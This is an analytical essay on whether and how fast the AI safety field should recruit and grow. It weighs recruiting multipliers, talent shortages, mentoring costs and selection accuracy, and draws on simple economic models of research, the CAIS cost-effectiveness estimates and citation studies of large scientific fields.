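Asya Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds recruiting and training, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), she compares spending a little time on alignment work with spending it persuading an equally talented friend to do such work for the rest of the friend's career. Persuading the friend almost doubles a person's lifetime contribution. Bergal says this multiplier argument depends on how good the person's own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent.

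A hypothetical example shows why the argument is attractive. A researcher with a 30-year career ahead who spends three months recruiting a friend gives up less than 1% of that career. The effort is worthwhile if it raises the friend's chance of having a similar career in the field by just one percentage point.

Recruiting the friend adds less work to the field if they would have joined anyway. Several people Bergal quotes describe being sped up more than persuaded. Julian Hazell, then a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, would probably have entered AI governance regardless, but a grant and a fellowship helped him become useful much faster. Catherine Brewer, also at Coefficient Giving, guessed that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety had saved her about six months. If the friend is also sped up by six months, the three months of effort in the example above add six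 months of work instead of 30 years. That is still worthwhile, but not if several recruiters each spend three months on the same person.

Several influences often contribute to one researcher's career. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, credits Harry Potter fan fiction, a summer camp, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and a mentor at Anthropic, among others. If each of these five claimed full credit for his career, adding up their claims would count him five times.

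Bergal offers her team's surveys as evidence that persuasion works, but says she has no rigorous way to compare recruiting with direct work. She thinks many recent hires at organisations such as METR, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams could help found or lead a recruiting organisation, and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told her he did not know how many of them had the ability, but he conceded that a rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days would have been badly wrong.

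A reader of *AI safety undervalues founders* thought people easily overestimate multipliers, because recruits drift from the right problem to an easier, useless one. This is a more serious objection than shared credit, which makes the multiplier smaller, because a recruit who drifts may add nothing and still take up a mentor's time.

### How recruiting can do harm

In an appendix, Bergal says such work can backfire when recruiters misrepresent key ideas to a wide audience, put off people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, or give power to individuals who make the field worse. One substantial harm she lists is the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and major effective altruist donor whom a US court convicted of fraud. Her best guess is that the benefits have been much larger, but she gives this as an overall impression and leaves out most of the opposing arguments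 she has heard. She expects good results mainly from thoughtful organisers who know the field well, and a field that expands its recruiting quickly will have trouble finding enough of them.

Her readers were more worried that recruiting supplies people to capabilities research. One of them defended recruiting with a made-up example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sends 500 more people to each side. The number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher would then fall from ten to seven. A commenter from MATS thought one new safety researcher might offset as many as a hundred new capabilities researchers, but also found ten plausible.

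The ratio is a poor guide to whether the world is safer. In the example, capabilities research also grows by 5%, and if that brings dangerous systems closer, all 1,500 safety researchers have less time. Whether the growth is worthwhile depends on how much 500 more people speed up AI. Bergal thinks they would hardly speed it up now that AI attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere.

Past recruiting is harder to defend. Another reader pointed out that worry about AI risk helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if recruiting is blamed for those companies, it has probably done more harm than good so far. Habryka replied that anyone who counts the costs so broadly must count the benefits as broadly, including a long public record of concern that people now turn to when they want to understand AI. He expects some recruiting to be extremely good and some extremely bad,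 depending mainly on whether it sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or to places that reward helping others see the situation accurately.

### Able people turned away

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn guessed that the field had between two and twenty times as many able people as places (Hobbhahn, 2023). The lower figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting work, and the higher one includes people who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. Hobbhahn had recently founded Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, and he admitted that this made him biased. He based his estimate only on his impressions of the people whom Apollo and other organisations turned away, and he thought the applicants in Apollo's first hiring round could have staffed a handful of new organisations.

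He proposed creating more organisations because he did not expect the existing ones to grow fast enough. Few people can do independent research on a grant, because most want colleagues and those with families avoid the risk. He suggested that funders pay groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year, including costs such as computing. A group could start by replicating other people's work and develop its own agenda later. Even if more than half of the new organisations failed, he thought little would be lost, because their members would otherwise have contributed nothing or joined capabilities teams.

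Hobbhahn agreed that mentors were scarce, but said that every mentor was once a junior and that many capable ones worked at large companies where they had little reason to teach. In response to the claim that a few exceptional people do nearly all the valuable work, he argued that nobody can identify them in advance and that they achieve more with a team. He added that the claim could justify stopping at any size, so it gives no reason to stop at a few hundred people instead of 10,000. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't establish where growth should stop either.

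Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) working mainly on technical safety grants, replied that new organisations often brought complications that grants to academics and career-changers did not, especially when the founders were young. She therefore set a higher bar for them. Hobbhahn had given almost no weight to the founders' time and had not considered the grant-maker's. Another reader feared that many small independent groups would leak dangerous findings, do capabilities research by accident and quarrel with each other, and wanted new teams to form inside established organisations.

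Another reader asked why advertised salaries were so high if able people were so plentiful. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said in 2026 that a shortage of people, not money, was holding back her organisation of 35, which offered up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider interview. She and Hobbhahn can both be right if employers want people who need no supervision and most of those they reject would need months of it. Hobbhahn thought employers had grown too used to hires who are useful from the first day, whereas other industries expect to train people. His critics would say that senior researchers have no time left to train anyone.

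Existing organisations sometimes overlook capable applicants. A machine learning engineer who had led a team commented under Hobbhahn's post that alignment organisations had been turning down their applications for a year and a half, and the comment led to a job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. It suggests that programmes share the names of promising candidates they reject. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* proposes joint recruitment rounds and a list of candidates employers have already assessed. These measures would recover some of the wasted talent without adding any organisations.

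### What delay costs

Hobbhahn also thought recruitment was urgent. He compared the 100 to 500 people he thought were working on alignment with the 130,000 on the Manhattan Project and the 400,000 on the Apollo programme, and concluded that the field might need to grow about a thousandfold. Cotra's median estimate for transformative AI was then around 2040, which would allow five years for each tenfold increase, but Hobbhahn preferred to plan for 2033 or earlier. He also wanted most of the growth to come early, so that people could build expertise and begin research that takes years to produce results.

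| Rate of growth | Per year | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff, 2022 to 2025 (McAleese) | 26% | 10 |
| Tenfold in eight years, Kidd's lower goal | 33% | 8 |
| Hobbhahn's pace for AI in 2040 | 58% | 5 |
| Hundredfold in eight years, Kidd's upper goal | 78% | 4 |
| Hobbhahn's preferred pace | 216% | 2 |

At McAleese's preferred pace, the number of technical staff would have grown about thirtyfold between 2022 and 2025 instead of doubling. His target is very uncertain, because most workers on the Manhattan Project built and ran factories, and the scientific projects he used for comparison had only 2,000 to 3,000 people.

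The case for haste doesn't depend on the exact target. If dangerous systems will arrive in five years and a newcomer needs one year of training, a hundred people who start now will provide 400 years of research before the deadline. If the field takes them on carefully, 20 a year, it gets 200. But a short deadline strengthens the case for haste only if training is short too. Bergal says the delay between someone's first contact with the field and useful work is often less than a year. If Wentworth is right that most newcomers need about five years, both plans produce nothing before the deadline, and the faster one takes up far more of the mentors' time.

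AI may also shorten the useful part of a research career. One of Bergal's readers guessed that perhaps half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. That reader would already put less effort into attracting beginners. Another replied that able recruits will use the same systems to fill gaps in their knowledge. The first reader answered that an AI could soon replace a person who manages a group of AI agents, at least if that person knows little about safety.

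The prospect of much more funding is another reason to recruit quickly. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Months earlier, a reader of Bergal's post had argued that such money would leave the field short of good people and projects, and that training programmes had to start early because they take time to produce results. Wentworth's warning about a sudden $100 billion from a government also applies, since a field that gets money faster than it finds good projects will fund bad ones.

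### Work that researchers don't do

Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. He concluded that it was now up to policymakers to act. Many supporters of recruitment likewise think the field most needs people who can turn research into laws, company practice and public understanding.

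*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), which announced a training programme run by Kairos and Constellation, argues that good technical and policy ideas have become more plentiful than the coordination and political will to carry them out. It forecasts that programmes for other kinds of work will train about 300 people in 2026, compared with 2,000 or more research fellows. One of Bergal's readers went further, saying that very little of what people in AI safety achieve comes from research, and that most of it comes from helping others understand what is at stake and from tools that help countries or companies coordinate.

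If this is right, much of the case against growth doesn't apply to these recruits, because a policy adviser doesn't add weak papers to the literature or compete for a research mentor. But some people in these jobs decide which research gets money and staff, so their poor judgement can do more damage than a poor paper. Kidd's critic thought MATS's biggest problem was that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher or even tried to do the kind of work the programme teaches, and that this made the programme harder to steer.

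People in the field disagree about how much an outsider has to learn. Participants quoted in *AI safety is maturing* thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement and outside contacts take years to acquire. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a long and difficult path into field-building even for people who have run effective altruism groups, and says there are almost no outside pools of candidates. A reader found this astounding, since the environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades. The field could hire managers from elsewhere without taking much of its researchers' time if a few weeks are enough, but if learning takes years, managers will need mentors as scarce as the ones researchers need.

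### Disagreements about facts and about values

The two sides often mean different things by a useful recruit, because they disagree about whether present research works. Kidd's critic asked whether the world would be any different if the people in applied safety had never worked in it, and judged that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was about as aligned as Anthropic's models. Kidd thought Anthropic's safety work had value and wanted more people doing it. This is a dispute about facts, but comparing today's models can settle only part of it, because both men care most about how systems much more capable than these will behave. How long newcomers take to become useful, how soon dangerous AI will arrive and how many recruits go into capabilities research are also questions of fact. Someone who changed their mind about all these questions could move from one side to the other without changing their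 values.

Values matter more when recruiters approach people who already do something worthwhile. One of Bergal's readers had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills or interests, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. A supporter from Kairos answered that AI was an emergency, and that many people, though not everyone, should drop what they were doing to work on it. The supporter knew two doctors from public health who now did exceptional work on AI risk, though their success doesn't show what their former patients lost.

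Even if both agreed on the size of the risk and how much one more person could reduce it, they could still disagree about the switch. One might give more weight to the people the worker is certain to help this year, and the other to a small chance of preventing a catastrophe. They might also disagree about how hard a recruiter may press someone who will bear the loss if the move fails. Another reader suggested that funders cover part of that loss for people who leave a job to start a field-building project, by promising them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if the project fails and they can't find other decent work.

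## Simple models of what an extra researcher adds

Much of the dispute depends on how the value of one more researcher changes as the field grows. Nobody has measured this for alignment, but a few simple formulas help show what each side has to assume and how large the assumed effects must be. Numbers below without a source are illustrative.

### Work that takes a fixed number of years

In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, described a toy model in which aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can split 900 of these into separate five-year projects. The other 100 form four sequences of 25 years each. Within a sequence every step depends on the one before, so adding people doesn't speed it up, though the four sequences can run side by side. If N people of equal ability start now, and N is at least four, they finish after

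max(1,000/N, 25) years.

Ten people need 100 years to finish the work. Forty people need 25, because four of them can work through the sequences while the other 36 do the 900 person-years of separate projects. A thousand people also need 25 years. 180 of them finish the separate projects in five years while four work through the sequences, and the other 816 never have anything useful to do.

Amdahl's law describes a similar limit in computing. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gives the speedup over one processor as 1/((1 − p) + p/N) when N processors can share a fraction p of a job. When p is 90%, the speedup can never exceed tenfold. Soares's researchers can also divide 90% of their work, but they can work 40 times as fast as one person because their serial work comes in four separate sequences. The length of the longest sequence therefore matters more than the total amount of serial work.

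Soares was answering researchers who justify work that advances capabilities by saying that it helps alignment more. If dangerous AI is 26 years away and such work brings it two years closer, the sequences don't finish in time, even if that work completes all 900 years of divisible research. His argument wasn't about recruitment, but it also applies to recruits who drift into capabilities research, since no number of colleagues doing divisible work can make up for the lost years.

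His numbers are a weaker argument against growth than they seem. He thought 1,800 people could realistically finish the divisible part in ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. That is 20 years of employment for each useful year. At that rate, finishing the divisible part in 25 years would take 720 people, rather than the 36 needed if every year of work were useful. McAleese counted fewer than 720 people in technical AI safety in 2025.

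More people also help if nobody knows which sequence leads to a solution. Suppose there are ten candidate theories, each takes 25 years to develop, and only one is right. A field that can staff only one theory at a time would take about 140 years on average to find the right one, while a field that can staff all ten would take 25. This works only if the extra people choose different theories, and Habryka doubts they will.

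Soares thinks observing the behaviour of present models is fairly easy to divide among researchers, while conceptual work is mostly serial. A field may have to train a generation in a half-right framework before somebody is both expert enough and young enough to replace it. He gives Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as examples of work that needed one person to think for years.

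A reader replied that all of Soares's examples came from theory and mathematics, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering work is easy to divide, as the rapid technical progress of wartime suggests. If alignment is more like engineering, most of the 100 serial years disappear. One of Soares's defenders answered that engineers can divide a task only after somebody has worked out how to do it in principle, which nobody had yet done for alignment. Another reader thought a practical craft without a complete theory might be good enough for systems slightly more capable than today's, which could then help with the next ones. Interpretability resembles both theory and engineering. It is experimental, but somebody had to find a workable way to describe what happens inside a network before many people could apply it.

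The result depends on how the longest sequence compares with the time available. If that sequence takes 25 years and the deadline is ten years away, a field of any size will miss it. If no sequence takes longer than five years, 200 people can finish in five years work that would take 40 people 25 years, so recruiting the other 160 is extremely valuable.

### Researchers who do the same work twice

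Even divisible work suffers when two people unknowingly divide it the same way. Economists who study growth have a standard formula for this. In the version that Charles Jones gives in *Growth and Ideas*, with slightly different letters,

new knowledge per year = δ·L^λ·A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of knowledge and δ is a constant for general productivity. The exponent λ measures duplication. When it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. When it is lower, some of the extra people find what others would have found anyway. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier. It is negative if people make the easy discoveries first, which Jones compares to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish.

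| λ | Extra output if the field doubles | Extra output if it grows fivefold | What the next researcher adds, compared with the average | How productive newcomers must be for a doubling to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 38% | 20% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 124% | 50% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 234% | 75% | 19% |
| 1 | 100% | 400% | 100% | 0% |

The last column allows for dilution, on the assumption that a weak researcher crowds the field as much as a strong one does, by taking up a grant, a topic and readers' attention. If λ is 0.5 and newcomers are on average less than 41% as productive as the people already there, doubling the field reduces its total output. If weak researchers don't crowd the others, total output still rises with every recruit, but more slowly. Critics who say growth reduces the amount of good research therefore need evidence of crowding as well as of weak recruits.

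Published values of λ vary widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for the whole economy, following work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and warns that duplication is hard to tell apart from ideas getting harder to find. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled the published estimates and reported an average of about 0.2. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that used labour as the measure of research, and the paper found some evidence of publication bias.

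Taken literally, 0.2 means that a thousand researchers make progress only as fast as one researcher working at four times the normal speed. Hardly anyone would believe that of a real laboratory, so λ can't be this low for very small groups. Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a fixed λ also fails for very large groups. With λ fixed above zero, enough people could make any discovery arbitrarily soon, but no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing up their work and putting it back together. He is writing mainly about automated research, and he thinks researchers have usually been scarcer. In alignment, the means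 would include mentors, managers and shared software, and a field that adds people without adding these gets little from the new people.

Nobody knows the value of λ for alignment. It would be hard to estimate, because the field's headcount and paper count have grown at such different rates and nobody agrees on how to measure its progress. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe how much such estimates depend on whom the analyst counts. In a new field, a narrow count can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing. They also found that in many practical cases no measure of research input explained progress significantly better than assuming that input made no difference.

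Most estimates of λ count all researchers equally, so if a growing field takes on weaker people, the fall in quality shows up as a lower λ. Someone who takes a low λ from such a study and then deducts more for weak recruits counts this dilution twice.

A person deciding whether to join will tend to look at what the average researcher achieves, but with λ at 0.5 the field gains only half that much from one more researcher. On the other hand, newcomers may overlook how their discoveries help later researchers. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, found that φ is on average a little below one, which would make this help large. Jones discusses both errors, along with the fact that inventors capture only part of the value of their inventions, and concludes that we can't tell from theory whether an economy does too much research or too little. For a field with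 a deadline, a high φ favours recruiting early, because early discoveries then have more years in which to help. But everything in A is assumed to be real knowledge, so the formula has no term for the mistaken ideas that Wentworth and Habryka worry about, which would slow later work.

### Searching for one very good idea

The duplication formula adds up everybody's discoveries, but many people in alignment think success will come from one or two excellent ideas and the rest won't matter much. *A model of strong link science and peer review* describes this distinction with two terms from the writer Adam Mastroianni. In a strong-link problem, such as a javelin contest, only the best result counts, while in a weak-link problem, such as getting a whole team over an obstacle course, the worst result determines the outcome.

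If alignment is a strong-link problem, what matters is the quality of the best try. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proved that after N tries, the chance that the next one beats all the earlier ones is about 1 in N, whatever the distribution of quality. That chance is about 1% after 100 tries and 0.1% after 1,000. How much better the new best try will be depends on the distribution.

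In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a try is better than x falls in proportion to 1/x^α. Extremely good results are uncommon but not vanishingly rare, and the best of N tries grows as N^(1/α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, doubling the number of tries makes the best one 41% better. Jones's slides on the same work show that in a normal distribution, which fits adult height fairly well, the best of N tries grows only with the square root of the logarithm of N. The formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* puts the expected best of 100 tries at 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 at 3.2 and the best of 10,000 at 3.9.

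| Number of tries | Best try, normal (mean 100, standard deviation 15) | Best try, Pareto with α = 3 | Best try, Pareto with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.08 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.15 | 4.6 | 10 |

The values in each column are scaled so that the best of 100 tries equals 1. Tenfold growth raises the value of the best idea by 8% in the normal case and more than triples it in the heaviest-tailed one. The venture capitalist's argument for funding nearly everyone works only if the distribution is roughly like the one in the last column.

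The model also assumes that the tries are different, so N counts distinct ideas, and Wentworth thinks newcomers bring few of those. Somebody also has to notice the best idea. Suppose that tenfold growth makes the best idea harder to find among the bad ones, and that an unnoticed idea is worth nothing. With α = 2, growth still helps unless the chance of noticing the best idea falls by more than about two thirds. In the normal case, a 7% fall is enough to cancel the gain.

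Some critics of rapid growth hold a view that can also support it. Habryka believes that a few people account for most of the field's chances of success, which suggests a heavy tail, and a heavy tail is the best reason to keep searching for more such people. His argument works if those people are already in the field and others can recognise them, because then it makes sense to protect their time. If the next such person is still an undergraduate, or a physicist who has never heard of alignment, the same heavy tail supports recruiting widely.

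Newcomers' backgrounds may matter more than their number. Jones treats new ideas as combinations of existing ingredients. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 combinations, counting the empty one, and an eleventh doubles this to 2,048. A newcomer who brings a concept the field lacks adds new combinations, while one with the usual training only helps try out the old ones. This fits Wentworth's wish to recruit physicists. Most combinations will be useless, however, an objection George Akerlof reportedly raised when his colleague, the economist Paul Romer, presented similar calculations.

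Some safety work is closer to a weak-link problem. If the safe release of a model depends on ten separate checks all being right, and each is right 99% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is about 90%. If hurried hiring lowers the reliability of each check to 95%, that chance drops to about 60%. A brilliant evaluator on one check cannot make up for a careless one on another, so recruiting many people in the hope of finding a brilliant one makes much less sense here than in basic research.

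### The time colleagues take from one another

Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New people need teaching, and everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. Communication overhead therefore rises roughly with the square of the group's size, which is how *The Novelty Bottleneck* summarises Brooks's law.

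Suppose each person spends 1% of their working time talking to each colleague. A group of n people then does the work of n × (1 − 0.01(n − 1)) full-time researchers. That is 9.1 for a group of ten and 25.5 for a group of 50, but only 1.0 for a group of 100, because each member spends 99% of their time talking to colleagues. Past about 50 people, each recruit reduces the group's total research time.

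Real organisations avoid this by not having everyone talk to everyone. If the same hundred people work in ten teams of ten, and one person from each team keeps in touch with the other nine teams, the number of links falls from 4,950 to 495. If each link takes 1% of both people's time, the group keeps about 90 people's worth of research time. The alignment field is already organised somewhat like this. Six hundred researchers could form about 180,000 pairs, but 67 organisations of nine, with one contact each, need only about 4,600 links. Publications also help, since one good survey article can replace hundreds of conversations.

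Brooks's law is therefore a reason to keep teams small, as Woods suggested in her reply to Habryka, more than a reason to keep the field small. But teams that rarely talk are more likely to repeat each other's work, which lowers λ. More communication between teams would reduce this duplication but take time away from research.

Mentoring is harder to fix, because newcomers all depend on the same few senior researchers. Suppose a newcomer takes 10% of a senior researcher's time for two years and produces nothing during that time. This uses 0.2 years of senior research time. If the newcomer then contributes 5% as much per year as the senior researcher, making up for the lost research takes four more years. If the newcomer contributes 50% as much, it takes about five months. If dangerous AI is five years away when the mentoring begins, the weaker recruit is a small net loss and the stronger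 one a large gain. Whether Habryka's complaint about senior researchers' time is right depends on where typical recruits fall between these two, which a programme could estimate from its own former participants. The estimate should also count the newcomers whom those participants later teach.

### Selecting from a larger pool

A programme that could tell strong applicants from weak ones would never have to worry about dilution, since it could advertise to the whole world and admit only the strong. Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test passes 80% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones. If b is the share of applicants who are strong, then the strong share of those who pass is

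0.8b / (0.8b + 0.1(1 − b)).

Now let the programme advertise more widely, so that it gets five times as many applicants but a smaller proportion of them are strong.

| | Narrow advertising | Wide advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 1,000 |
| Strong applicants | 10 (5%) | 20 (2%) |
| Strong applicants who pass | 8 | 16 |
| Weak applicants who pass | 19 | 98 |
| Strong share of those who pass | 30% | 14% |
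| Expected strong participants if there are 27 places | 8 | 3.8 |

The wider search finds twice as many strong people (16), but their share of those who pass falls by half, to 14%. Kidd can correctly cite the first result and his critic the second.

If there is room for everyone who passes, the extra advertising brings in eight more strong people and 79 more weak ones. This is worthwhile if one strong researcher gives the field at least ten times what a weak one takes from it in mentors' time, money and attention. The ratio could easily be much higher than ten under a heavy-tailed distribution, though it may be lower in weak-link work.

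The answer changes if the programme can mentor only 27 people. After the narrow search, it fills those places with eight strong people and 19 weak ones. After the wide search, it has 114 people who passed and no further way to tell them apart, so it ends up with about four strong people and 23 weak ones, despite spending more on advertising. It would need 57 places to get eight strong people from the wide search.

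A second test is cheaper than 30 more mentors. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, the wide search is left with about 13 strong people and ten weak ones, and the 27 places are enough for all of them. The same two tests would leave the narrow search with about six strong people and two weak ones. Wide advertising is then clearly better, even with no extra mentors. MATS, which admits a much smaller share of its applicants than it used to, seems to be relying on something like this.

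The value of a second test depends largely on whether its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Someone who has learned to look like a promising researcher in a written application, as Kidd's critic feared, may manage it in an interview too. If every weak person who passes the first test also passes the second, the second test makes things slightly worse, because it still rejects a fifth of the strong ones. A trial project is harder to fake than an application, but someone has to read the results. Spending an hour on each of 800 extra applicants takes 20 working weeks, and if only senior researchers can judge them, the programme uses up the scarce time it was trying to save.

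### Putting a price on quality and quantity

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a model that weighs the number of recruits against their ability, the relevance of their work and the cost of finding them. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures all this in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, at the peak of a career, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. For everyone else CAIS applies a series of multipliers:

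The number of QARYs per participant equals job weight × ability × the total, over a career, of (time worked × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI).

The job weight is 1 for a research scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or a doctoral student. The benefit of a programme is the number of QARYs its participants produce minus the number they would have produced without it.

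CAIS begins with a simple example in which a $200,000 programme teaches ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. The programme moves them from irrelevant subjects to robustness for a career that starts in two years and lasts 58. Each participant adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6, or 58 per million dollars, before discounting. CAIS counts research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today. With that discount, the 58 years count as about 2.9, and the programme produces about 0.6 QARYs.

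The full model gave these estimates:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students, with scholarships | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Stipends for undergraduates to do safety research | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
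| Paying a very able scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a very able doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The last two rows show funding research directly, for comparison. CAIS assumed that both people had ten times the average ability and worked on trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), which it considered ten times as relevant as robustness. It still estimated that the undergraduate stipends were twice as cost-effective as funding the scientist.

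CAIS called its inputs first-pass guesses and said that people should use the models to support decisions, not to make them. The least certain input is relevance. CAIS said that switching between two plausible views about which research matters could change a programme's estimated benefit by a factor of a thousand. Ability makes much less difference. CAIS let average ability vary with the size of a programme, but for students who had not begun a doctorate it stayed between about 0.9 and 1.1. CAIS explained that researchers' publication records may turn out to differ by several orders of magnitude, but that nobody can be nearly so confident about such differences in advance. If that is right, a programme gains more by getting recruits to work on the right problem than by admitting slightly abler ones, but people like Wentworth and Hubinger disagree about which problems are right.

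The discount rate is nearly as contentious. At 20% a year, a research year eight years from now is worth about a sixth of one today, so programmes for young people score lower. CAIS justified the rate partly by arguing that subfields grow exponentially at first, so if interpretability had begun a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. That argument relies on a larger subfield being a benefit, which critics of growth dispute. Someone who expects dangerous AI soon can defend a high rate without that assumption.

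A rough calculation in the discussion of *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, a study of a programme where newcomers work on research projects in teams, put the camp at 333 QARYs per million dollars. This is close to CAIS's figure for stipends but doesn't confirm it. The calculation assumed that a new researcher costs $30,000 to produce and does ten quality-adjusted years of work. Assuming five years instead would halve the result.

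The main limitation of QARYs for the dispute over growth is that they are added together, so ten researchers with an ability of 0.1 count the same as one with an ability of 1. This is reasonable for running experiments but badly wrong in a search for one excellent idea. The model also can't give a researcher a negative value, so it can't represent someone who misleads colleagues or crowds out better work. CAIS said that it ignored interactions between programmes, although programmes compete for the same mentors and jobs. It counted the cost of staff time as the staff's wages, not the value of the research they would otherwise have done, so a programme could score well while keeping some of the field's best people from their own work.

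## Statistical studies of large and growing sciences

CAIS's model adds up researchers as if they never hindered one another. Databases of papers and patents from other sciences, which have grown for decades, offer a way to check this assumption. Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, so it can show what tends to accompany a field's size but not whether size is the cause.

### More papers than anyone can read

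The study closest to the critics' case is Chu and Evans's *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). They analysed 90.6 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations those papers received. Web of Science, a commercial index of journals, sorts papers into 241 subjects, and Chu and Evans measured a subject's size by its annual number of papers.

They proposed two ways in which a large volume of papers could slow a field's progress. One is that it overloads readers. People with too many papers to judge each on its merits instead understand a new paper by its relation to a famous one. Authors then present their work as an extension of something well known, and an idea that fits nothing familiar is less likely to get past reviewers or find readers.

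The other is that new ideas crowd each other out, which Chu and Evans explain with a sandpile. If grains fall slowly enough for the pile to settle each time, a single grain can occasionally start an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small slides run into each other and none gets far. Similarly, people in a small field can pass a good paper along until everyone knows it, while in a crowded field newer papers compete for the same readers before it has spread.

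The citation data fit both accounts. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the share going to the less-cited half had fallen from 43.7% to slightly over 20%. The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Across all subjects, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000 (1 would mean that the order stayed the same). Papers that reached the top 0.1% typically took nine years to get there in small fields and less than a year in the largest, which suggests that papers in the largest fields no longer become famous by gradually gathering readers.

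Large fields also tend to be old, and researchers in a mature field may keep citing the same papers because those papers are good. The figures above imply that the correlation rises by about 0.25 for each tenfold increase in papers. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans tried to separate the effects of size and age by comparing each subject only with itself and allowing for the calendar year. The rise was then 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing would produce. Well over half of the raw difference therefore seems to come from the passage of time and differences between subjects.

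The supplement also has evidence on whether newcomers are to blame. In electrical engineering, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a top-0.1% paper when the field was ten times larger. The field's size when the author entered it made very little difference. So experienced researchers change how they read when there is too much to read, and choosing better recruits wouldn't prevent that.

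It is less clear that a fixed list of famous papers means slow progress. The most-cited article in molecular biology, which describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample, dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982. Biologists keep citing it because they still use the method, and Chu and Evans themselves say it would be hard to call molecular biology stagnant.

### More researchers for the same rate of progress

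Economists have measured progress by results instead of citations. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats the growth rate of an industry or product as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Across the industries, products and firms it covers, the number of researchers rose substantially and their productivity fell sharply.

Their best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. Research productivity therefore fell by about 6% a year over roughly 45 years, halving every 11 years.

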